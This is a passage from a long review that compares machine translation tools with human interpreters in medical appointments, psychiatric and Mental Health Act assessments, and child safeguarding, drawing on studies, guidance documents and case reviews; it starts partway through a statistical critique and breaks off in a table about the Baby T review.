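The app made clinically significant errors in 28 passages and the interpreters in 4, so the number of passages in which only the app made such an error (*b*) exceeds the number in which only the interpreter did (*c*) by 24. The statistic is largest when *c* is zero, which gives 24² / 24 = 24, so the abstract's 45.07 is impossible. The 24.00 in the results implies that *c* is zero. For linguistic errors the totals were 28 and 17, so the statistic cannot exceed 11, and 19.78 is also impossible. The correct figures still show differences that are unlikely to be due to chance, so the conclusion still holds.

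The paper's Burmese error counts are harder to explain. The app made clinically significant errors in eight passages but linguistic errors in only four, even though the clinician was supposed to review only passages with a linguistic error. Perhaps the linguistic count leaves out passages that the researchers had marked as partly wrong. The 84 translations also provide less evidence than 84 independent ones would, because they come from the same 14 passages, and one very convoluted passage could cause errors in all six languages.

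The conditions were also not quite equal, because a researcher read the passages aloud into an iPhone for the app, while the interpreters worked from the original recordings. A clear voice close to the phone probably helped the app, although the doctor's own intonation might have made it easier to tell where one thought ended and the next began. The interpreters couldn't ask the doctor to clarify, which is an important part of their job. LingualAI's interpreters also worked from recordings, so both studies may underestimate what an interpreter can do in the room.

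The biggest gap in the Georgia State study here is that it tested only what doctors said to patients. Drawing on a systematic review, Kokorelias and colleagues report that error rates rise when AI translates into English. The difficulty of each direction can also vary by language. *Evaluating Communicative Success in Machine-Translated Conversation* (Haznitrama and Oh, 2026) tested software on film and television subtitles in Arabic, Bengali, Indonesian and Korean. Bengali was easy to translate into but the hardest to translate from, and Arabic was the reverse. A hospital that tests an app only on its doctors' instructions could therefore be badly wrong about how well the app translates patients' answers.

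### Common and less common languages

Software generally learns a language from existing text and translations, and far more of this material exists in Spanish than in Somali. The effect of this gap is clearest in studies of written translation, which have more data. Written translation is also easier, because the software doesn't have to recognise speech.

*Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence vs Professionally Translated Discharge Instructions* (Martos, Fields and colleagues, 2025) compared Microsoft's translation software with professional translators. The researchers took 34 sets of discharge instructions given to families at Seattle Children's Hospital and divided them into 148 sections. Other professional translators, who did not know which version was which, checked both for errors that could delay care, impair it or cause harm.

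| Language | Software: sections with such an error | Professional: sections with such an error |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 7% | 7% |
| Vietnamese | 41% | 14% |
| Simplified Chinese | 52% | 20% |
| Somali | 92% | 13% |

Harmful errors included telling parents to check the position of a "test tube", instead of a feeding tube, before each feed. The study's non-inferiority margin, 0.20 points out of 5, was stricter than LingualAI's. Even in Spanish, the software narrowly failed on meaning, because the confidence interval reached exactly 0.20, although the average gap was only 0.08.

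These figures look much worse than those in *Evaluation of the accuracy and safety of machine translation* (Kong, Fernandez and colleagues, 2025), which tested ChatGPT-4 and Google Translate on instructions from emergency departments. The tools translated at least 90% of sentences accurately into Spanish and Chinese, and no more than 6% of the instruction sets had the potential to cause clinical harm. Part of the difference comes from scoring sentences rather than whole sections. If 90% of sentences are accurate and errors fall at random, about a third of four-sentence sections will contain at least one error. The Seattle study also used different software and counted errors that would only delay care.

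Kokorelias and colleagues report that Kong and colleagues found lower accuracy in Russian, about 89% for ChatGPT-4 and 80% for Google Translate. Because Russian is not a rare language, Kokorelias and colleagues attribute the lower accuracy to the clinicians' long, awkward sentences. *Accuracy of GPT vs Google Translate*, a conference poster by Khoong, one of the same researchers, describes another weakness that has little to do with how common a language is. In Chinese, Google Translate was more likely to mistranslate sentences about when to come back to hospital, which are some of the most important in a discharge leaflet.

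The labels "common" and "less common" are rough guides to how accurately a tool will interpret a language. Vietnamese was classed as common in the Georgia State study, and the app handled it fairly well, but the Seattle software made serious errors in 41% of Vietnamese sections. The Georgia State study used only 14 passages per language, so one more error would have raised its figure for Vietnamese by seven percentage points. A hospital would do better to test the tool it plans to buy in the languages its patients speak.

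The gap in machine translation quality between widely used and less widely used languages may also be closing. *Multi-Method Validation of Large Language Model Medical Translation* (Anyaegbuna, Perez Guerrero and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Kimi K2 on 22 patient leaflets about cancer and vaccines. The models translated the leaflets into eight languages and back into English, and a program scored how closely the result matched the original in meaning. Tagalog and Haitian Creole averaged 0.952 and the widely used languages 0.948, with no statistically significant difference. If spoken translation has improved in the same way, it will become harder to justify excluding machines on the grounds that they serve smaller language communities badly.

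This evidence is encouraging but limited. The paper acknowledges that failing to detect a difference does not prove equivalence, which would require a non-inferiority test. The less common languages did score lower on another automated measure, which compared the output with professional translations (0.837 against 0.879).

Automated scores can also miss reversals of meaning, the kind of error that matters most in a reserved conversation. In *How Far Can Machine Translation Quality Take You?*, Mohammed, Naszadi and Niculae (2026) had AI players negotiate through translation software in the strategy game Diplomacy. The software sometimes turned "disarmament" into "armament". These reversals had almost no correlation with an automated quality score (0.08), but they did correlate with more failed moves (0.32). The translation programs were small, freely available models, and the game has little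 in common with medicine, but losing the "not" from "she did not cry" reverses the meaning in the same way.

### Differences between systems

A third medical study kept the languages the same and varied the software. *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT, Google Translate, and UD Talk for Chinese-to-Japanese Translation* (Chao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used material from 20 real heart and lung appointments at a hospital in Taiwan. Eight medical interpreters rated the accuracy of 40 short exchanges from 0 to 5. ChatGPT (GPT-4o) had a median score of 5, while Google Translate and UD Talk, a Japanese captioning app, each had 2. Fourteen Japanese residents of Taiwan gave similar ratings for satisfaction. The satisfaction table gives the 5 to UD Talk, but its columns are probably in the wrong order, because the text puts ChatGPT ahead and UD Talk's translations were identical to Google's in 87%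 of all exchanges.

The result provides little evidence of how machines compare with human interpreters, because no human interpreted the same conversations. It is also only a partial test of machine interpreting, because the researchers pasted accurate transcripts into ChatGPT and Google Translate, so neither had to recognise speech. Only UD Talk worked from sound, with an assistant reading the transcripts aloud. An investigator also chose which exchanges to rate and left out any that all three systems had translated identically, so the ratings don't represent a typical appointment.

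The study does show how much the choice of software can matter. In one exchange, a relative said that a patient's kidney readings were very bad and that he could not have any more injections. Google Translate and UD Talk split the Chinese term in the wrong place and produced a sentence about the "index finger" of his kidney, while ChatGPT correctly referred to kidney function. The interpreters said that ChatGPT often made implicit meanings clear and repaired broken sentences, much as a human interpreter would.

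These repairs can introduce new errors. In ChatGPT's Japanese version of the same exchange, the relative says someone told them that injections were out of the question, but the Chinese sentence doesn't mention anyone telling them this. The addition is probably harmless in a heart clinic. In a disclosure of abuse, though, it could matter a great deal whether a child saw something or heard about it from someone else. A listener is also less likely to question the invented version because it sounds more natural than "the kidney's index finger".

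The researchers also told ChatGPT who was speaking and which clinic the conversation came from, information that the other systems lacked. Haznitrama and Oh measured how much such instructions can help by testing seven systems on a set of difficult scenes. The systems met 36.4% of the criteria for a successful translation when they were told only to translate, and 51.3% when they were also given the context of the scene, guidance on purpose and tone, and notes on the two cultures. Two hospitals could therefore get noticeably different results from the same model, depending on how their suppliers had set it up.

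All ten systems that Haznitrama and Oh compared were best at conveying basic meaning, worse at conveying the speaker's intention, and worst at matching politeness and social relationships. Better instructions did not remove this weakness. An AI model judged the translations and other models played the listeners, so the exact figures are somewhat uncertain. But LingualAI's human raters found a similar pattern, with a small gap in meaning and a larger one in cultural appropriateness.

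### Prepared speech and spontaneous talk

None of the medical studies above was designed to test speech-to-speech models, and several tested software that was already ageing. In a more recent comparison outside medicine, conducted in February 2026, Ding tested five commercial products, including the translation functions in Microsoft Teams and Tencent Meeting, against 26 human interpreters translating from English into Chinese. The source material was a prepared speech on AI by Rishi Sunak, the former British prime minister, and an unscripted interview with Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic. Two expert raters counted errors in meaning, treating five minor errors as one major error.

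The strongest system beat 22 of the 26 interpreters on one passage from the speech and 21 on the other. On the two passages from the interview, it beat only 3 and 6, and no system beat more than 10 there.

The causes of the errors also differed between the speech and the interview. In one passage of the speech, the raters traced four of the strongest system's five major errors to faulty speech recognition. In the interview, recognition explained only 18% of the same system's major errors, and many of the others came from a failure to follow the context. Four of the five systems translated "that march has just been constant", a remark about steady progress, as if it referred to the month of March, but none of the interpreters did. Better microphones and speech recognition would therefore help more with prepared speech than with conversation.

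The systems also had trouble with two people talking. When one speaker said "thank you for having me" and the other replied "Not at all", one system merged the turns into a sentence thanking the host for *not* having the speaker there in person. None of the five systems marked changes of speaker in its translation. In the toddler's case, this could make it hard to tell which parent had said that nobody was in the room when she fell.

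Humans and machines with similar scores tended to make different errors. In one interview passage, the three best systems averaged 11 major errors of meaning or logic and almost no major omissions. The four human interpreters with the closest scores averaged about six errors of meaning and more than five major omissions. Ding argues that distortions may be riskier than omissions because they give listeners wrong information with no sign that it is wrong. This is plausible, but leaving out "he said he'd do it again" can also do serious harm. The stronger interpreters mostly dropped less important details, while the weaker ones also lost many main points.

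The contrast comes from one speech and one interview, so it could partly reflect the speakers or the interview's faster pace. The interpreters also worked simultaneously, which put them under more time pressure than an appointment where people pause for them. One of the products, Doubao, may use a single model instead of a chain of models, but Ding scored the on-screen text and did not say which product received which score. The comparison therefore can't show whether working directly from sound helps a system convey fear or hesitation.

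### From routine appointments to reserved conversations

The medical comparisons above all used routine material, such as sinus treatment, blood pressure tablets, heart clinics and discharge leaflets. None included a disclosure of abuse, a panicked emergency call or a psychotic episode. The figures for human interpreters are no more reliable a guide to these conversations than the figures for software. An interpreter who makes clinically significant errors in 5% of a doctor's explanations may make more when a child is crying, or when the interpreter is also upset.

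A disclosure depends heavily on who did what to whom, but none of the medical studies scored this separately. Mohammed and colleagues tested a simple version of it. They had four small models translate very short stories about one person, then asked native speakers how many people each story involved. In Romanian, readers correctly counted one person in only 78% to 88% of the translations. The models often switched the person from "she" to "he", which made one person seem like two. The stories were originally in English, and larger models would probably do better. But a similar error in translating a child's account could make it seem that a second adult was present.

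Delay and poor sound make emergency calls harder to interpret, and studies that score translations of clean recordings largely miss both. In *Corpus of Cross-lingual Dialogues with Minutes and Detection of Misunderstandings* (2025), annotators examined 14 machine-translated meetings between two people and found 222 misunderstandings. They attributed 36.5% of them to translation errors, 19.4% to technical errors and 14.4% to system delays. Meetings are calmer than emergency calls, and participants can usually start again.

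Some of the scoring standards would have to change for a psychotic patient, because disordered speech can be a symptom and a psychiatrist may need to hear it in the interpretation. LingualAI's raters rewarded fluency, Ding's raters marked systems down for carrying over hesitations and false starts, and the interpreters in Chao and colleagues' study praised ChatGPT for repairing broken sentences.

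Researchers could test all three kinds of conversation without putting anyone at risk. LingualAI's team already used scripts and role-playing speakers. Actors could improvise a disclosure or an emergency call around a fixed set of facts, with crying, interruptions and background noise. Software would translate some performances and human interpreters would translate others. The raters could then check which facts reached the listener, which changed in translation, and how long each took to arrive.

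## Mental health conversations: studies of clinical talk and translation tests

In a psychiatric assessment, a fluent translation can mislead, because a confused patient who sounds clear may also sound well.

### Speech as a symptom

Young, Napier and colleagues, in *INforMHAA Project Guidance & Resources*, describe what assessors in England listen for. A patient may choose the wrong word or an archaic one, leave words out, repeat the same few words, speak unusually fast, or fall silent while searching for a word. Disordered thought can make sentences impossible to follow. Young and colleagues advise interpreters not to tidy such speech or try to make sense of it. This goes against interpreters' habits, since most people who use an interpreter want to understand what the other person means.

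An invented example shows what tidying can remove. A psychiatrist asks a woman how she has been sleeping. A faithful English version of her answer might be:

> "They close the night. My mother, the window is for counting, they... I'm tired. I want to sleep and not be in anyone's way any more."

A smoothed version might be:

> "I haven't slept well because of the window. I'm tired and I'd like to sleep without disturbing anyone."

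The smoothed version answers the question sensibly, whereas the faithful one jumps from the night to her mother to a window, which may be a sign of disordered thought. She doesn't explain who "they" are, so the psychiatrist would want to know whether she thinks somebody is persecuting her. Her last sentence is the most worrying because it can be an indirect way of saying that others would be better off if she were dead. A psychiatrist who heard that sentence would probably ask about suicide, while one who heard the smoothed version might prescribe sleeping tablets.

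Even with the faithful version, the psychiatrist may wonder whether the interpreting caused the confusion. The interpreter can settle this by adding that the original sentence was just as broken. Young and colleagues suggest that assessors explicitly invite such comments. Software could in principle add them too, but the systems Fantinuoli describes usually don't indicate uncertainty.

### How certified interpreters handle confused speech

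Human interpreters, including trained ones, also tidy up what people say. *Interpreter-mediated psychiatric assessments* (2023) is a study of ten assessments filmed at Lausanne University Hospital in Switzerland, in languages including Albanian, Somali and Tamil. All eight interpreters held a Swiss federal certificate in public service interpreting. Two clinicians who had not taken part in the consultation marked the moments that helped or harmed it, and a linguist analysed those moments.

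After a man from Somalia described the killing of his sister in one assessment, the psychiatrist asked what he remembered of that time. He answered in fragments about his mother, his sister, a boy, people who "were sick" and a "she" who had a lot of worries. The interpreter kept many of the fragments and warned the psychiatrist that he hadn't answered the question directly, which the clinicians found helpful. But he hadn't made clear who was ill, and she said it was his mother, so the psychiatrist heard a slightly more orderly story than the man had told. His difficulty telling it may have been a sign of strong emotion.

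Interpreters also softened what psychiatrists and patients said. A psychiatrist asked a woman who had left her family and country whether she had realised what she was doing. The interpreter added a choice, asking whether she was ready or just had to leave. The woman chose the second option, which let her avoid the reflection the psychiatrist was hoping for. Another patient, told to take a housing problem to the social worker, replied "I want to see her". The interpreter left this out, so the psychiatrist heard only a weakened version of the patient's doubt that a psychiatrist was any use to her.

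The study explains much of this as protecting people's dignity. A translation program has no relationship with the psychiatrist to protect, so it might well have translated "I want to see her" without changing it. That would be an advantage, but the researchers did not test any software.

Another of their recordings shows an advantage of using a human interpreter. A young man from East Africa, asked whether he was single, said he had been married for four months and then moved his open hand away from his shoulder. The interpreter asked him whether he meant that the couple had split up, and passed on the answer with a clearer gesture of her own. Software working only from sound would have missed the separation, because he never put it into words.

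Some of the interpreters' errors had simple causes. One patient said he had been a professional athlete for nine years and a junior champion of the former Yugoslavia. After repeated interruptions by the psychiatrist and the patient, the interpreter said only that he had been on a junior professional team. The clinicians thought the full answer pointed to a narcissistic personality. The study recommends shorter turns, or whispered interpreting while the patient is still speaking, and above all a conversation beforehand about what the psychiatrist needs. Interpreters may avoid relaying confused speech unchanged because they fear the psychiatrist will blame their language skills.

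A hospital could give a language model similar instructions, such as to leave broken sentences as they are and point out unclear pronouns. Instructions helped with film dialogue in Haznitrama and Oh's tests, but researchers would need a separate test to find out whether a model can translate psychotic speech without repairing it.

Ten consultations can show how smoothing happens, but they are too few to show how often. The problem is probably worse with untrained interpreters. In South Africa, where psychiatric staff sometimes ask security guards to interpret, *‘The doctor doesn’t understand Xhosa and the service user doesn’t understand English’* reports that guards struggle to interpret everything a patient says when the patient is delusional or swearing. The guards said they tend to make sense of what patients say before passing it on.

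### Figurative language and the six-patient study

Smoothing can hide a symptom, but translating too literally can create one. Tougas, Chan and colleagues, in *The Use of Automated Machine Translation to Translate Figurative Language*, a study published in 2022, give examples from Spanish:

| What the patient says | Word for word | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| Se me despega mi cabeza | I peel away my head | I lose my mind |
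| Eso se me está llenando el cerebro | This is filling my brain | This is overwhelming me |
| Me siento que no sirvo para nada | I feel like I don't serve for anything | I feel like I'm worthless |

A psychiatrist who read "I peel away my head" might suspect a delusion about the body. The interpreter or program has to know whether such a phrase is an ordinary way of expressing distress in that language or would sound strange to any of its speakers. Questions can also be misunderstood. Young and colleagues suggest checking with the interpreter how to phrase them, and give the example of asking a deaf person whether they hear voices in their head.

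The Californian researchers studied six Spanish-speaking patients with psychiatric disorders. Each had two assessments. In one, an English-speaking psychiatrist interviewed the patient through a human interpreter. In the other, a Spanish-speaking interviewer spoke to the patient directly, and software later transcribed and translated the recording so that an English-speaking psychiatrist could watch it with subtitles.

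| Average per patient | Human interpreter | Software |
|---|---|---|
| Patient's words per minute | 45.8 | 90 |
| Figures of speech per minute | 0.20 | 0.61 |
| Figures of speech translated accurately | 52% | 30% |

The patients were talking to somebody who spoke their language, and no machine took part in the conversation, so this isn't evidence that patients open up to a machine. Much of the difference in words per minute also arises because an interpreter who waits for each sentence to finish then repeats it in the other language, which leaves the patient only about half the time to speak.

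The difference in figurative language is harder to explain this way. Based on the averages, patients used nearly seven figures of speech per thousand words without an interpreter and just over four with one. Patients may simplify their speech when they have to keep stopping, as Tougas and colleagues suggest, or they may have felt more at ease with a Spanish-speaking interviewer. If the stopping is the cause, a live translation app that makes people pause could have the same effect.

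Six patients are too few to show whether the software or the interpreters translated figures of speech more accurately. The reported statistics imply a confidence interval of about minus 14 to plus 58 percentage points for the interpreters' lead, so the software could have been more accurate. The percentages may also rest on very few phrases, because patients used only about one figure of speech every five minutes with an interpreter. The safest conclusion is that both methods got figurative language wrong often enough to justify a psychiatrist asking what a striking phrase means.

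The software is also old, and many of its mistakes began with faulty transcription. Its accuracy was 40% for the three patients interviewed over Zoom and 20% for the three interviewed in person. Newer language models probably handle idioms better, but there is still little research on translation tools in mental health care. Kreienbrinck, Hanft-Robert and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the use of translation technologies to overcome language barriers*, found only a few studies, and none that focused on how the tools affect trust between patient and clinician.

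### Suicide risk

Suicide risk assessment depends on distinctions that are easy to lose in translation. A patient who hopes not to wake up has what clinicians call a passive death wish, while one who has been saving tablets has a plan and may need help the same night. Health.vic, the health department website of the Australian state of Victoria, recommends a qualified interpreter for these assessments, partly to avoid omissions. It discourages using family or friends, to protect the patient's confidentiality and avoid causing shame. A mother may deny that she wants to die if her son is interpreting.

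Alkhatib, Currie and colleagues (2026) interviewed ten clinicians and three patients at Qatar's public mental health service, where many staff speak little or no Arabic, for *Patient and clinician experiences of language barriers*. The clinicians said untrained interpreters could miss suicidal thoughts and passive death wishes. The interviewer worked as an interpreter in the same service, which may have influenced what her colleagues told her, but their concern fits what the South African guards said about their own interpreting.

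A clinician can ask about suicide directly. "Are you thinking of killing yourself?" is a short, plain sentence of the kind that software usually translates well, but a human interpreter may be tempted to soften it, as the one in Lausanne softened the question about leaving home. Young and colleagues advise assessors to remind interpreters that some questions sound hard and that they shouldn't be afraid to reproduce the tone. The patient's answer is more difficult, because the clinician has to judge how much weight to give a "no" that follows a long pause, or a reply such as "not today".

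None of these studies measured how often either method gets a suicidal statement wrong. Tougas and colleagues' trial excluded people with suicidal thoughts or plans, and the Lausanne researchers excluded patients if filming might harm their treatment. Both decisions are understandable, but the case for human interpreters here therefore rests on clinical experience and on what researchers have observed with other patients.

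### Assessments under the Mental Health Act

In England and Wales, the Mental Health Act 1983 allows a seriously ill person to be detained in hospital if they pose a risk to themselves or others. An Approved Mental Health Professional, usually a social worker, makes the decision after considering medical recommendations, usually from two doctors. The Act requires this professional to interview the person "in a suitable manner" but doesn't specify who should interpret.

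The Code of Practice for England goes further by recommending registered, qualified interpreters with expertise in mental health. It says that relatives, friends and untrained interpreters should interpret only in exceptional cases. Professionals need a cogent reason to depart from the Code. This gives human interpreters firmer backing in mental health care than in most of English healthcare, where local managers largely decide.

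Young and colleagues drew up their guidance after surveying 132 of these assessors and 24 interpreters, among other research. They advise assessors to tell the interpreter several things before the interview:

- It is not a routine mental health appointment, and the person may end up in hospital against their will.
- The person may be hallucinating or very withdrawn, or may pose a physical risk to those in the room.
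- Certain points must reach the person precisely, because the assessor has a legal duty to explain them.
- Some ordinary words have special legal meanings. The "Nearest Relative", for example, is not the next of kin, and for some detentions the assessor must check that this relative doesn't object, which is different from asking for consent.

The assessor should not share the person's medical history with the interpreter. The interpreter should say whether they have met the person before, point out anything unusual in how the person speaks, and say if they doubt that the person understands. They can explain cultural points but should not give an opinion on the person's mental health or on whether to detain them. In a short debrief afterwards, the interpreter can describe any disordered language they could not mention earlier, so the assessor can put it in the report. If the interpreter raises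 a new safeguarding concern that needs investigation, they must also give the assessor the information to record.

A language model could take some of this briefing, such as the legal terms, but the voice is a harder problem. Young and colleagues warn that a remote interpreter's disembodied voice may confuse or distress someone who hears voices, and they want assessors to make every effort to get an interpreter in person. A tablet that speaks aloud raises the same concern. Text on a screen would avoid it if the person can read and is well enough to concentrate.

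Practice often falls short of the guidance. Most of the assessors in the research assumed that agency interpreters had interpreting qualifications, but many have only fluency and experience, and specialist mental health courses for spoken-language interpreters hardly exist in the UK. Assessors should consider stopping an interview if the interpreter can't convey key concepts, or is too distressed or hesitant to work properly. They are reluctant to do so because finding another interpreter takes time, and the delay can distress the person waiting. When nobody suitable is available in time, the guidance permits a relative or another professional to interpret as a last resort.

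It is hard to know what harm these compromises cause. The national data on assessments don't have to include the person's language or whether an interpreter took part, so researchers can't readily check whether people who need interpreters are more likely to be detained.

### Translating "to section"

People in Britain call this kind of detention "sectioning", after the sections of the Act that permit it. In *Translate* (2026), a book about language access in public services, the linguist Lucas Vieira reports how translation software handled the word in tests from late 2024. Given an English passage about the Act, Google Translate turned "to section you" into the Portuguese "secá-lo", which means "to dry you". DeepL and Microsoft's translator both used a verb that means to cut something or divide it into sections.

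GPT-4 did much better, with a Brazilian Portuguese phrase meaning "to be involuntarily admitted to hospital". This could still mislead somebody from Brazil, where the law distinguishes involuntary admission, requested by a relative or another person, from compulsory admission, ordered by a judge. In Swahili, GPT-4 produced phrases about placing the person under special supervision or special care. A professional translator judged these incorrect and said that no single Swahili word would do, so the patient would need a full explanation.

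The Swahili mistake may be the most dangerous because "special care" sounds reasonable. A patient who reads that the hospital intends to dry him will probably realise that something has gone wrong, and so may the staff when they see his reaction. But a patient who accepts "special care" may not understand that he can't leave or that he has a right to appeal. Detention can last up to 28 days under section 2 and up to six months under section 3, so he could lose a good deal of time because of the misunderstanding.

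Vieira's *AI Translation in Critical Services* quotes a mental health advocate who answered a 2019 survey of machine translation users in the UK. The advocate used machine translation to tell patients detained under the Act about their rights. An interpreter later said that written information from Google Translate had been "almost unintelligible". Without the interpreter, the advocate might never have known. Asking a detained patient to repeat their rights in their own words is a less reliable check than usual, because confusion could come from the translation, the illness or the shock of being locked in a hospital.

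GPT-4 is now several generations old, and current models may not make the same mistakes. They would be easy to test on this vocabulary before anyone relies on them. A hospital also has little reason to machine-translate standard information about rights, since Young and colleagues note that NHS leaflets are available on section 2 in 26 languages and on section 3 in 27. The leaflets don't help patients who can't read, and they don't answer the questions a frightened patient is likely to ask next.

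### Privacy, availability and the views of 175 people

Some patients would prefer a machine because an interpreter from a small community may know them, or because the interpreter's dialect can reveal a class, religion or political background that the patient fears. Young and colleagues heard of rare cases in which an existing relationship between interpreter and patient led to a safeguarding referral. Alkhatib and colleagues found that an interpreter's presence can make a patient who feels persecuted less willing to trust the conversation. Their participants' suggestions included professional interpreters, staff who speak the patient's language, and AI-assisted tools.

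Kreienbrinck and colleagues heard similar preferences when they interviewed 175 people in Germany, South Africa, Romania, the Netherlands and China between November 2023 and December 2024. The participants included 54 service users, 38 relatives and other supporters, 32 interpreters and 27 healthcare workers. One service user in Germany preferred translation apps to having another person in the room. Others valued being able to speak for themselves without arranging for someone to come.

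Most participants nevertheless considered the tools useful for simple exchanges, such as confirming a date of birth, but inadequate for emotional or complex ones. They described mistranslated idioms and a form on which one misread accent mark turned a question about religion into one about debt. A German healthcare worker thought that relationships make up 80% of psychosocial communication, and that humour and warmth disappear when people have to speak in a strict order. A Dutch participant worried about where accounts of rape would be stored and whether they could leak. Many wanted an interpreter who could also use the technology to check a term.

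These are opinions about the tools of 2023 and 2024, and some concern physical illness. Interpreters also have a professional interest in the answer, but supporters and service users shared many of the same reservations, so that interest doesn't explain them all.

The best argument for machine translation is that it is available when interpreters are not. Interpreters failed to turn up without notice several times for one counsellor in Vieira's research, who used Google Translate to explain the situation to clients who spoke no English. A dementia support worker used it to calm very distressed patients who would otherwise have needed physical restraint and sedation, although staff were not really supposed to use it. A mistranslated "we are trying to help you" might confuse such a patient further, but restraining someone who doesn't know why is also harmful.

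Mental health staff already use translation apps regularly. Kreienbrinck, Hanft-Robert and colleagues (2026), in *Healthcare providers’ use and acceptance of translation technologies in multilingual healthcare settings*, surveyed 443 providers in Germany and Romania in late 2025, 43% of whom worked mainly in mental health or psychosocial care. Over the previous three months, 65% had used a translation app, 49% had relied on a patient's adult family or friends, 23.5% had used an underage relative or friend, and only 19.6% had used a qualified interpreter. App use was lower among psychologists, psychotherapists and social workers, at 53%.

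The sample was self-selected, so the exact shares may not hold elsewhere, but 83% of all the providers had used Google Translate at work, while only 4% mentioned a language model such as ChatGPT. Better results from the newest models will do little for psychiatric patients if clinicians use whatever tool is already on their phones.

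## Safeguarding: a child's death review and frontline workers' accounts

Social workers carry the same apps into family homes. How somebody speaks there can matter as much as what they say, as in a psychiatric assessment. Safeguarding conversations are also difficult because somebody in the room may want the interpreting to fail.

### What a safeguarding conversation must achieve

A victim of abuse has to decide to tell a stranger about it, often while afraid of the abuser, of deportation or of losing their children. The abuser may also be listening. Vieira interviewed 18 UK social workers for *Translate*, published in May 2026, and heard that even an accurate interpreter can stop a disclosure. In one case, a mother and the interpreter had seen each other at the temple, and the mother "suddenly clammed up" while talking about the sexual abuse of her child.

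Children sometimes take back what they have said about abuse. The NSPCC's *Summary of the National review into child sexual abuse within the family* (2024) reports that professionals often accepted this without asking why and treated it as evidence that the abuse had not happened. They also gave too little thought to children who had English as a second language. Mistranslation could make this worse, because a child who says "he didn't do it again" will seem to be retracting if the interpreter or software omits "again".

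What the person says may become evidence, so exact wording matters. In English law, penetration is part of what separates rape from sexual assault, and rape carries a longer sentence. The BBC reported in 2023 that police had temporarily dropped an Arabic-speaking victim's rape case, partly because an interpreter had used the phrase "sexual assault". The child protection procedures in *Working with qualified and registered interpreters* tell social workers to check beforehand that the interpreter is prepared to translate the exact words, especially those about sexual abuse.

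A wrong word in an early record can mislead a court months later. In 2024 a family court considered whether two parents from Afghanistan had injured their children. The Professional Interpreters Alliance's *Concerns about inappropriate interpreters and use of Language Line* (2024) quotes the judgment at length. Professionals had often chosen Farsi for the mother, whose language is Dari. At the hospital, a man she had never met interpreted by telephone while staff asked her intimate questions about one of the children. The English record said she had answered "yesterday" to a question about when something happened, but when a Dari interpreter later retranslated some of the police documents, her answer turned out to be "I don't know".

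Courts in these cases look for changes in what each parent says from one stage to the next. An invented "yesterday" could therefore make the mother's next honest answer look like a contradiction. The police had also used the father as her interpreter when they cautioned and arrested her, although they had reason to suspect either parent or both. The judge said this was wrong. The father needed an interpreter throughout the court case.

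The court found that the parents had not caused the injuries, according to Family Law Week's *LB Croydon v D (Critical Scrutiny of the Paediatric Overview)* (2024). Interpreting was only part of the problem, as the judge also found the medical evidence "flawed and wholly unreliable". But the case shows that having a human interpreter on the phone is not always enough. The telephone interpreter came from LanguageLine, which lists child protection among the calls for which human interpreters are essential. Footage from a police officer's body-worn camera eventually showed how badly the father had interpreted.

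Written statements need similar care. The Financial Remedies Journal's *M & R (Children) (Refusal of Legal Aid Costs)* (2025) reports that a judge in another family case adjourned a hearing because solicitors had improperly prepared the statement of a mother who did not speak English.

The social worker also has to judge how a parent reacts. A parent who looks shocked, argues or can't follow a simple condition gives some indication of whether the child will be safe at home. Bethany (a pseudonym), a social worker in Vieira's book, described long side conversations between interpreter and client that she couldn't follow. She accepted that they were sometimes clearing something up, but she needed to know if a family was struggling to understand and which part had surprised them.

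Her colleague Gisella worried more about losing her tone of voice. At a training session she attended, half the group watched a video of a couple arguing while the father shouted and broke things, and the other half only heard it, as a child in the next room would. The argument seemed more violent to the listeners. Gisella has to explain this to parents who insist that their child was asleep or too young to understand, and she thinks it takes a stern tone that Google Translate can't easily reproduce. Handling the phone also weakens the message, because everyone has to wait for the translation and then look at the screen. Another social worker struggled to sound reassuring through an app to families who feared that she had come to take their children.

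Newer speech models may carry over more of the speaker's tone, but Gisella would still have no good way to tell whether a sentence that sounded stern to her sounded stern in Romanian or just rude.

### Relatives and children as interpreters

A relative, like the uncle in the toddler's case, is often the quickest interpreter to find. Safeguarding Warwickshire's *Use of Interpreters, Translators and Others with Special Communication Skills* (2025) warns that relatives have emotional attachments and could be the abusers. It advises against using relatives, and particularly children, as interpreters where there are safeguarding concerns, but allows relatives to arrange appointments and find out what language help the person needs.

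Even this smaller role can cause problems. One of the social workers arrived for a visit and found the child with the mother, who spoke little English. Nobody had arranged an interpreter because the father, who spoke fluent English, had been dealing with the council.

Relatives who interpret may also want a particular outcome. A family told a mental health social worker that their relative needed no interpreter, then began interpreting during the assessment. The social worker believed they wanted the person in hospital and would probably draw out answers that led to that, so she rescheduled the assessment with a professional interpreter. Gisella said she would rather use Google Translate than a relative for a similar reason. A mother might say "Tell her to leave my house right now", and her son or daughter might report that she was fine with the visit. An app has the advantage of having no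 stake in the result, but it can still mistranslate a refusal as agreement.

A ten-year-old who interprets for her mother may have to describe her father's violence to a stranger and then go home with him. She may soften the story to protect one of her parents, or she may be a victim herself. Social workers still find it hard to avoid using child interpreters altogether. When they do use one, they may monitor the exchange closely, help the child through the difficult parts or stop the conversation.

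A trained interpreter can tell the social worker about a problem that the translated words don't convey, which an untrained relative is unlikely to do. A wife may glance at her husband before every answer, or use a phrase that sounds harmless in English but would alarm anyone from her region. A briefing can settle how to raise such things, as it can before a Mental Health Act assessment. *Working with qualified and registered interpreters* says the social worker should make clear when the interpreter should translate everything and when to summarise. The interpreter must not act as the family's representative.

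Surrey Safeguarding Children Partnership's *Working with interpreters and others with special communication skills* also has the professional and the interpreter agree when the interpreter will explain cultural points that professionals might overlook. This is usually at the end of the interview, unless an overlooked point is disrupting it.

Interpreters may bring their own views to the conversation. The procedures in *Working with qualified and registered interpreters* include asking interpreters what they understand and believe about female genital mutilation, forced marriage and honour-based abuse. Megan, another of the social workers, always asks the interpreter and the family whether they know each other. She also asks them to say so if they later discover that they come from the same village.

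### The death of Baby T

In October 2017 a girl of just under eleven months, whom the official review calls Baby T, died in a London hospital. A babysitter had shaken her and possibly thrown her. A court convicted the babysitter of manslaughter and imposed a six-year sentence, the Barking and Dagenham Post reports. The review describes repeated failures to communicate with the mother, an asylum seeker from Vietnam who spoke no English. It does not attribute the death to translation, and it says the mother was not to blame.

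| Contact with the mother | Language help | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| A parent and infant support worker tries to reach her, from October 2016 | Text messages through Google Translate | The attempts failed |
| The same worker visits, with a neighbour's help | Google Translate | It proved unsatisfactory, so the service decided to use an interpreter for all future visits |
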